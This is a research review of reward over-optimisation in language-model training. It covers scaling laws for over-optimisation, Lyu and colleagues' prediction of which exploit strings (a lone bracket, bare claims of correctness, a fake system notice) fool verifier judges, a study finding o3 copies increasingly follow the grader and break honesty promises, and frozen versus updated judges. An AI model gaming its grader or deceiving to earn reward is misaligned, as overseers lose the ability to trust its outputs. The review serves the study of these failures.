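To test whether a policy learns to exploit a judge during ordinary training, experimenters usually train it with a frozen judge's score as the only reward. At intervals, they also score the policy's outputs with a hidden measure of the true objective, which has no effect on the updates. If both scores rise, the policy is improving. If the judge's score keeps rising while the hidden measure falls, training has reached over-optimisation. Tiwari and colleagues trained policies against process reward models this way, with final-answer accuracy as the hidden measure.

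Good hidden measures are rare because developers who have a reliable measure that is easy to run usually train on it directly. Some experimenters therefore use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and don't use the check to train the policy. Others treat a large reward model's scores as correct and train smaller judges to imitate them.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, because tracing a whole curve with human judgements would have cost too much. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices. Each smaller model then served as a frozen judge for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold model's score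 was the hidden measure.

They optimised against the judge in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. In both cases, the KL distance from the starting policy measures how far optimisation has gone. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

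$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β depend on the judge and on the method. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the judge's errors catch up. Setting the derivative to zero gives the position of each peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
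| Gain in gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 147 answers. By d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the gain is gone, and the answer the judge scores highest is on average no better than a random one. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

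The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. Gao and colleagues also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the judge's own score.

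The two methods are hard to compare by KL distance. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the judge's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small judge gave its highest score to "A sponge" among ten answers, to an answer about a tornado among 100, and to one about a pothole among 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado answer far below the sponge, but the pothole answer slightly above it (0.55 versus 0.48).

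The gold model evidently has flaws too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not cover the gap between the labels and what people really want, and that reward models may be strongly correlated with each other. If a small judge shares errors with the gold model, the hidden measure can't detect them, and the true decline would be steeper than the curves show.

### What changes the curve

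Larger judges were harder to over-optimise. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all judges, while β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the judge's size. Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small decrease in β can shift it substantially. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the best gold score from 1.8 to 3.1.

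More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of all sizes did little better than chance. Guessing gives an error measure of 0.693. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the error only from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. There was weak evidence that judges with equal error on new comparisons resist optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

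The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less from training than the smaller one. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between judge and gold score was also almost the same. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence about much larger policies. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

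If the judge's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would keep rising, so such errors can't explain its fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, as the policy's answers move outside the range the judge was trained on. They expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

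Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's choices to stand in for the true objective. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

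Gao and colleagues found the effect of data harder to describe than that of judge size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law that includes the amount of preference data. They derive it as an upper bound on performance and prove that a suitable procedure can reach that bound. In their experiments, the gold model had 70 billion parameters and the judges had 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and did better than the alternatives they tried. It held for best-of-n and for a method that shifts the policy's probabilities towards high scores. Past a certain distance, they say, performance levels off or falls. The gold model is itself learned, so it may share errors with the judges.

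### Which exploit does a policy find?

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict before training which exploit would appear, something a curve of average scores doesn't show. They used verifiers as the judges and a list of 14 known exploit patterns, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

Their prediction uses *exposure*, the starting policy's rate of producing a pattern multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses a step, 4% of them are a lone bracket, and the judge accepts a lone bracket 60% of the time. About 6 exploits are then rewarded at each step. A second pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses would be rewarded about 0.7 times a step. Testing the judge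 alone would identify the second pattern as the bigger danger, even though training reinforces the bracket almost nine times as often.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was mathematics with whole-number answers. The policy almost never produced the 14 patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of them replaced with exploit strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern received each dose once. This separated the production rate from the false-positive rate. In ordinary training the two might rise together, for instance if a judge accepts formats that the policy already favours.

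Each run then lasted 300 steps of reinforcement learning, with the frozen judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. The hidden measure was a program that compared the policy's final answer with the reference. It agreed with a manual check on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. Every ten steps, the policy wrote 200 answers to separate test problems. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

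There were 36 main runs with seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges with hard and easy problems and the three starting policies.
- Nine runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
- Three control runs used policies with nothing planted.

The judge was exploited in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five runs, it was highest on neither factor.

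The 12 successes are not fully independent because the runs shared three starting policies. The false-positive rate alone is also a better predictor than these counts suggest. For a randomly chosen pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate and 85% for the production rate. A developer who can only test the judge would therefore learn a lot about which patterns are dangerous, but would often be wrong about which comes first.

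Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. With x as the number of rewarded exploits per step at the start, the first exploitation came at about step t, where

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\log x$$

Doubling the exposure therefore roughly halves the wait. For the example above, the formula gives about step 43 for the lone bracket and about step 410 for the rarer pattern, which is after the end of a 300-step run. Exposure probably matters because a pattern needs a few hundred rewards before it spreads. In the main runs, exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation began, and no pattern that started below 1.92 rewards a step was exploited.

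### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues fitted the timing formula after the main runs, so they tested it on ten new ones and recorded their predictions beforehand.

In four of these runs, a rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had patched that weakness. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four, while the false-positive rate predicted none. In those three runs, the predicted start times were steps 55, 61 and 66, and exploitation began at steps 60, 80 and 50. In the run where exposure was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but already accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern gave the policy almost no advantage. In two of the four runs, the rule blocked the pattern exploited first in the original run. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, because the policy exploited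 another pattern instead.

The other six runs used only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different results. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Run | Planted pattern | Rate of production | False-positive rate | Rewarded exploits per step | Exploitation |
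|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that "advanced algorithms" produced a correct answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | From step 60 |
| 1 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | None |
| 2 | A lone bracket | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | From step 40 |
| 2 | The words "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | From step 50 |
| 3 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | From step 60 |
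| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | None |

All six came within the predicted time range, but 27% to 38% earlier than the central prediction, so the formula may predict times that are too late when few patterns compete.

In run 2 of the table, "Thought process:" later replaced the bracket. Such replacements occurred in six runs overall, and each time the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. Group-based reinforcement learning explains this, because an answer gains only if its reward is above the average of the group sampled with it. At first that average is low, so the pattern that collects rewards fastest spreads first. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average approaches the pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that fools the judge more often can still gain. Exposure therefore identifies the first exploit, but in longer training the false-positive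 rate probably matters more, if the policy still sometimes produces the pattern with the higher rate.

### Hard prompts and accurate judges

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time. Easy problems, which it solved about 76% of the time, had none, even for patterns that earned up to 9.4 rewards a step. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, seven had exploitation only on the hard set, and none had it only on the easy set.

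A rewarded answer counts for more when few others in its group are rewarded. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted exploit gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only accepted answer of the eight, but only 0.54 if six are accepted. In the first ten steps of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. The judges accepted about 15% of exploits on both sets, so they were no easier to fool on the hard problems. The two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect. But Tiwari and colleagues' policies, which learned to exploit their judges almost completely, were also working on problems far too hard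 for them.

Developers most want their models to improve on hard problems, so avoiding those problems is an unattractive remedy. A developer could instead start with problems the policy can often solve and move to harder ones later, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to how safe it was to train against. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to verify answers, and used both the original and the fine-tuned version as judges. On the policy's own answers, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original was 93.3% accurate. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%.

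On hard problems, all three starting policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge during training, but only one learned to exploit the less accurate judge. Each pair of runs began with the same policy, so the difference must come from the judges. Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own training runs and explained it by saying that a policy can be too weak to find the flaw. Exposure makes this explanation more precise, because a policy can miss a flaw by rarely producing the string that triggers it.

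The most resistant of the seven, xVerify, accepted no planted string on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.8-27B, a general model released in 2026, was nearly as resistant, accepting "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and no other string. Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against it because they calculated that even the most frequently planted patterns would earn too few rewards. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released the same year, accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems, so recent models are not all resistant.

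### How far the result reaches

These experiments used one small policy on one kind of task, and the detectors covered only known patterns. A larger policy may find exploits that nobody has listed, and an auditor can't use exposure to rank a pattern they don't know about. In the main runs, planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any developer would include by accident. The runs with two patterns are more realistic, but they cover only three pairs and two judges.

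Without planting, the patterns were so rare that no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. If the timing formula held for patterns this rare, exploitation would begin after about 11,000 steps, even with a judge that accepted every exploit. That is a very long extrapolation, and the patterns could also disappear before they earned enough rewards. Still, 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence about a run of tens of thousands. One of Zhao and colleagues' own training runs collapsed into phrases of this kind, so a policy can come to produce them without deliberate planting.

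### Aiming at the grader

In the loophole experiments, the policy can exploit the judge without representing that one exists. It happens to produce a bracket, the bracket earns a reward, and training makes brackets more common. A more capable model might reason about what its grader is likely to accept and write that on purpose. Here a *grader* is any automated process that scores a model's outputs, such as a learned judge or a program that runs tests.

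*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers want. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either, because the model may act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

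Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs to see whether its behaviour changed too. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so the model could not simply copy behaviour it had read about.

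The method depends on the two parties having conflicting preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others probably agreed. A model that wrote loops because "the grader likes loops" might then have been trying to please its users.

If R₁ is the rate of a style when the grader prefers it and the users do not, and R₂ is the rate when the preferences are swapped, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

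$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the copies favored the grader more as training continued. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and a fictional law. This makes it less likely that training just made the model more responsive to any document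 it had read.

The largest effect came from a test in which the model had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a task. A late copy of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap on the log-odds scale grew from about 0.7 in the earlier copy to 4.2 in the late one. The late copy had already broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that it became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour in that condition seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

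Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues had not trained that version themselves.

This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning *can* increase reward-seeking, but it comes mainly from one training run and from coding tasks. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the documents could have favoured one party in a way the experimenters overlooked. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does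 suggest that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking would also make exposure less useful, because exposure treats a policy's habits and a judge's flaws as separate quantities that a developer can measure beforehand. A model trying to satisfy the grader produces more of whatever it predicts the grader will accept, so its rate of producing an exploit can change as soon as its predictions do. It would probably favour predictable flaws, such as a preference for confident wording, over arbitrary ones, such as the acceptance of a lone bracket. Such a model is also much closer than an image generator to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant, because it acts on information about the proxy.

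Researchers have begun to study which kinds of training favour such a strategy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very rare start if the training is diverse enough.

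A hypothetical example shows how training on more environments can favor general exploits over narrow ones. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment earns 6 rewards a step when all training uses that environment. If training is spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick earns 0.06. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards might appear in only 0.1% of responses and succeed half the time. If it works in every environment, it earns 0.13 rewards a step regardless of how many there are. The habit therefore earns far less than the trick with one environment, but about twice as much with 100.

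## Experiments that compare frozen with updated judges

An updated judge can in principle stop rewarding an exploit that a frozen judge would keep rewarding. To test this, experimenters can train the same model on the same task against each kind of judge, then compare the results by a hidden measure. Three experiments from 2025 come close to this design, but in each the two judges also differ in some other way.

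### Imitating a teacher

Distillation trains a small language model, the *student*, to imitate a larger one, the *teacher*. The student often can't match the teacher's word probabilities directly, because the owner of a commercial teacher usually releases only its text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the task into a GAN for text, called Generative Adversarial Distillation. The discriminator scores answers to prompts, and is trained with the Bradley–Terry rule to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student, which is the generator, is then trained with reinforcement learning to raise the score the discriminator gives its answers.

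The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each discriminator started as a copy of its student with an extra output for the score. In a warm-up pass through about 200,000 prompts, the student learned to copy the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The two networks then learned from each other for two more passes.

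For the frozen comparison, Chi and colleagues gave a student the same kind of warm-up, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. Within about 300 steps the student was reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for the teacher on the main test set. With the updated discriminator, they saw no reward hacking over what they call thousands of steps, although two passes at 256 prompts per step come to only about 1,560.

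This looks like the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Plain imitation already brings a student's answers close to the teacher's in length, so the frozen discriminator was probably trained on few very long answers from either model and had to extrapolate when scoring them. An updated discriminator trains on long answers as soon as the student starts writing them, and learns to distinguish them from the teacher's answers.

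The two discriminators also had different training before reinforcement learning began, because one had trained for two passes on a single fixed student. A cleaner test would copy the whole setup partway through a run, then freeze the discriminator in one copy and keep updating it in the other. Farnia and Ozdaglar came closer to this with image GANs. They froze the discriminator at the end of training and kept training the generator, which ruined the images.

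Answers also got longer with the updated discriminator, but by much less. The largest student's average rose from 322 tokens to 439, a third more than the teacher's. The extra length may explain part of this student's score, which was slightly higher than the teacher's (52.1 versus 51.7). GPT-4o graded the answers, and its instructions listed level of detail as one of the qualities to rate. A model trained only to imitate also has no obvious way to surpass its teacher.

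For each student, Chi and colleagues also reported the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, and the length condition screens out the failure that the comparison is about. This selection weakens the scores as evidence that updating the discriminator prevents milder exploits, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 1,300-token answers, because their length can be counted directly.

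Human raters compared the adversarially trained students with the original models and with students trained by plain imitation. The adversarial students won more than half the time in almost all comparisons and lost less than 30% of the time. The raters did not see answers from a student trained against the frozen discriminator, so the results support the method as a whole but don't show how much of the gain comes from updating the discriminator.

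Increasing the discriminator from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Gao and colleagues, however, found that larger *frozen* judges were harder to over-optimise. With an updated judge, balance between the two networks seems to matter more, perhaps because a discriminator much stronger than the student gives it little useful signal, as in image GANs.

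### Retraining a mathematics judge during the run

Mathematics allows a better hidden measure, because experimenters can check the answers without using another language model. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that reads a question, a reference answer and a policy's solution, then scores the solution's correctness from 0 to 1. It was right on 89.4% of test cases, compared with 84.2% for a verifier six times its size.

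They then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with this judge frozen and with the judge updated. With the frozen judge, accuracy on the MATH500 test set rose from 54.6% to 58%, then fell below 52% near step 120 as the reward rose to nearly 1. This rise and fall in accuracy is the usual course of over-optimisation. With the updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

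In the final results, the policy trained against the frozen judge collapsed further than those figures suggest, solving only 29.7% of MATH500. The paper gives this policy's average over five tests as 38.91%, but the five results it lists average 29.17%. With either average, the difference between the frozen and updated judges is large. A second policy, a Llama model, fell from 38.5% to 24.8% on average with the frozen judge and rose to 42.7% with the updated one.

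The updates work as follows:

1. A rule-based program extracts the final answer from each of the policy's solutions and compares it with the reference answer.
2. One of the solutions that the program accepts becomes the positive example.
3. A language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the answer is wrong.
4. The judge trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

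The program suits this role because the solutions it accepts are usually correct (345 of 360 in a test). It recognised only 63% of all correct solutions, mostly because it can't read answers in unusual formats, but the judge needs only one good example per question.

The wrong examples are altered versions of correct solutions, so the judge, unlike a GAN's discriminator, never trains on the policy's own exploits and can't have learned to reject them from examples. More likely, the pairs taught it to rely on the final answer, which is the main difference between the two solutions in each pair. If so, a judge trained on the same pairs beforehand and then frozen might have resisted just as well, but Hong and colleagues did not try this.

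The judge became harder to exploit, but its accuracy on the test cases stayed near 89.7% throughout the run. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that such accuracy is a poor guide to how safe a judge is to train against.

Policies trained directly on the rule-based program's verdicts also did nearly as well, averaging 57.5% and 42.2%, within about half a point of the policies trained with the updated judge. Updating the judge requires both the program and reference answers, and a developer who has these gains little from the judge. The method would be more useful where a program can check some outputs but not most of them.

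### A frozen judge that did not collapse

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller difference. Their 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator divides a mathematical solution into short slices and labels each one sound or unsound. The reward for the 7-billion-parameter policy is the share of slices labeled sound, plus one point if the final answer is correct.

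The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Final answer and frozen discriminator | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Final answer and updated discriminator | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Each edition has 30 problems, so the advantage of updating the judge is less than one problem per edition. The results average three training runs with ten evaluations each, so the advantage is less likely to be due to chance.

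Training against the frozen judge improved the policy here. The reward for the final answer probably explains why, because a policy that wrote plausible slices without solving the problem would lose that reward. Tiwari and colleagues' policy had no such reward, and it learned to promise a solution and stop. Training also lasted only 400 steps, so a slower exploit might not have had time to spread.

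As in Cooper, the updated judge received extra information. It earned rewards for distinguishing the policy's slices from slices of reference solutions, and for verdicts that matched the correctness of the final answer. Accuracy on the 2024 problems was 59.4% with one reward alone and 60.2% with the other alone. Some of the gain over the frozen judge may therefore come from additional training data about good solutions, whether or not the judge also needed to adapt to changes in the policy.

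The distillation experiment separates these explanations better. Both of its discriminators trained on the teacher's answers, so the frozen one mainly lacked the student's later output. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a judge has to see *current* outputs, although its measure of quality is the weakest.

### Updating the criteria

Changing a language-model judge's prompt can also change the judge, even when its parameters stay fixed. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, used a frozen judge that scores each answer against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for the prompt being answered. A single model with 8 billion parameters learned both to answer prompts and to write rubrics, alternating between the two.

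After 500 policy updates, this model averaged 73.0 on eight tests, most of them with checkable answers. Policies trained with four kinds of fixed rubric averaged between 70.1 and 71.1. Three other methods that also update the rubrics or the judge averaged 68.6, 70.8 and 71.3, two of them below the best fixed rubric. These results suggest that updating can easily fail to help, but the comparison is less clean than the three from 2025 because the methods differ in many ways besides updating, and the count of 500 leaves out the steps spent on rubrics.

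The policy learns nothing from a prompt if all eight of its answers get the same score, and the rubrics addressed this weakness rather than exploits. In a run that switched between policy and rubric training on a fixed schedule, all eight scores were equal for 27% to 32% of test prompts up to step 800 and for 44% at step 1,000. The new method, which switches when too many scores become equal, kept the share at around 24%.

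The method trains the rubric writer on pairs of answers that the old rubric scored almost equally, and rewards a new rubric for widening the gap in the same direction. Nothing outside the system checks whether the higher-scored answer is better. If the old rubric scored the worse answer slightly higher, training widens that error. A judge that is updated throughout a run can therefore still become more confident in a mistake.

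### Restoring variety in live music

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. Several frozen learned models rewarded it for chords that fit the melody. The policy has to choose each chord without access to the note that will sound with it, so a few chords that suit most notes are a safe choice. Policies trained on this reward ended up repeating simple chords that were harmonious but dull, despite a KL penalty, a bonus for randomness and a rule against playing one chord more than four times in a row.

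The remedy was a discriminator trained to tell the policy's chord sequences from those of real songs. Its input was the chords without the melody. Its score D entered the total reward as −log(1 − D), so a repetitive sequence that scored well with the harmony judges lost reward for being unrealistic. A version that also received the melody restored less variety, possibly because it could memorise particular songs.

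Wu and colleagues limited how often the discriminator trained, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy. During the first 200 policy updates, it trained after every fifth update. After that, it trained only when its reward to the policy had averaged more than 1.0 over the last three updates (a D of about 0.63), so the policy had to be fooling it fairly often before it could train again. The discriminator trained 67 times in 1,000 policy updates, and only 27 of those came after the first 200, so it was effectively frozen for most of the run, with occasional corrections.

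Diversity, roughly the number of distinct patterns in the generated chords, was 20.8 without the discriminator and 26.6 with it, compared with 27.9 for real songs. Harmony, the share of time in which the melody note belonged to the chord, rose slightly, from 0.476 to 0.497. Results were similar when training was repeated with three random seeds. The diversity measure compares chord sequences using the internal representations of one of the reward models, so it is not fully independent of the training signal.

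Twelve experienced musicians then played with three unnamed systems. They gave the new one the highest average ratings for how well it matched their melody, how fast it adapted and how much control they felt. The last two ratings were significantly better than those of an earlier system, ReaLchords, which was trained on harmony without a discriminator. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But ReaLchords was also trained on fewer songs and without the bonus for randomness, so the discriminator may not be the only reason for the difference in ratings.

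The experiment is often relevant to discussions of updated judges, but it contains no frozen discriminator. Its ablation removes the discriminator entirely, so it shows that adding a second judge trained on real songs restores variety. A discriminator frozen after the first 200 updates might have done equally well, or it might have accepted unrealistic sequences that the policy found.

Another ablation shows a limit of updating. When Wu and colleagues dropped the rule-based penalties and kept the discriminator, the policy learned to raise its reward with sequences that broke the basic format for writing a chord. Real songs contain no such sequences, so the discriminator could in principle have learned to reject them. Perhaps its updates were too rare, or the harmony rewards outweighed it. Restoring a single penalty for invalid sequences made the chords valid again.

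### Why an updated judge forgets

A judge that trains only on current outputs can lose what it learned about earlier ones. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, analyse this for the distillation method of Chi and colleagues. Let τ(y) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y to a prompt, and let q(y) be the probability of y among the *negatives*, the answers that the discriminator learns to score below the teacher's. The best possible discriminator gives y the score

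$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + c$$

where c is the same for all answers to the prompt. This is the same ratio that determines a GAN's optimal discriminator. In the original method, the negatives all come from the current student, so the scores change whenever the student does.

Suppose the teacher gives an invented fact in 1% of its answers and the student gives it in 50%. Leaving out c, an ideal discriminator scores the fact at log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9, and training makes the student give it less often. Once the student gives it in only 0.1% of answers, the ideal score rises to log(0.01/0.001), or +2.3, which rewards the same invented fact because the student is now less likely than the teacher to state it. A real discriminator may not move that far, but it also has few examples left that would train it to penalise the fact. The student can then drift back, much as a GAN's generator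 returns to a kind of image it had stopped producing.

Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's answer and an older answer from the student. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool, but the student still learns only from its new answers. If the pool dates from when the student stated the invented fact half the time, about 25% of the negatives contain it, and its best score is −3.2 instead of +2.3.

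An example with two possible answers illustrates a milder effect. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student reverses those rates. With only the current student's answers as negatives, the best discriminator scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If recent students gave each answer half the time, mixing in their answers in equal parts changes the negatives to 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on one version of the student.

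In this two-answer case, the smaller gap would not affect the student's training, because the training algorithm rescales the scores within each group. Replay can affect the training only when there are more than two kinds of answer, because it then changes some gaps more than others.

The pool's older answers also introduce a bias, because the correct gap for the current student is 2.77. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the scores more accurate on average if it reduces their variance by more than the square of this bias. The proof assumes this condition, so whether it holds in a given run has to be tested.

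Students trained with the pool scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than students trained without it in all 24 combinations of two students, three language-model graders and four sets of prompts. The 24 results are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers. The score is the student's grade as a percentage of the sum of its grade and a reference answer's grade. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, moving from 49 to 50 points means improving from about 7.7 to 8. The gain is therefore small, and it depends on graders that could share a bias toward the same style.

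The discriminator was also steadier with the pool. In one run of 748 updates without the pool, its accuracy on new answers fell below 50% six times, meaning it scored the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not. With the pool, this happened once, and the lowest accuracy rose from 41% to 46%. Ma and colleagues point out that each discriminator faced a different student, so the improvement can't be attributed to the discriminator alone. There was also only one such run with the pool and one without.

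The pool holds 4,096 comparisons and each step adds 256, so it covers only the last 16 steps. A failure that disappears for longer than that drops out of the pool. The experiment therefore supports keeping very recent comparisons, but it doesn't show whether a longer memory would stop a student from returning to an exploit hundreds of steps later. It also doesn't compare updated with frozen judges, because both discriminators kept learning.

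### Updates need genuine examples

Each update to the judge requires labels. Labeling takes almost no work for a GAN's discriminator, because every real image counts as good and every generated image counts as bad. The distillation discriminator uses the teacher's answers as good examples, and the music discriminator uses real songs. In Cooper, the labels come from reference answers and a program.

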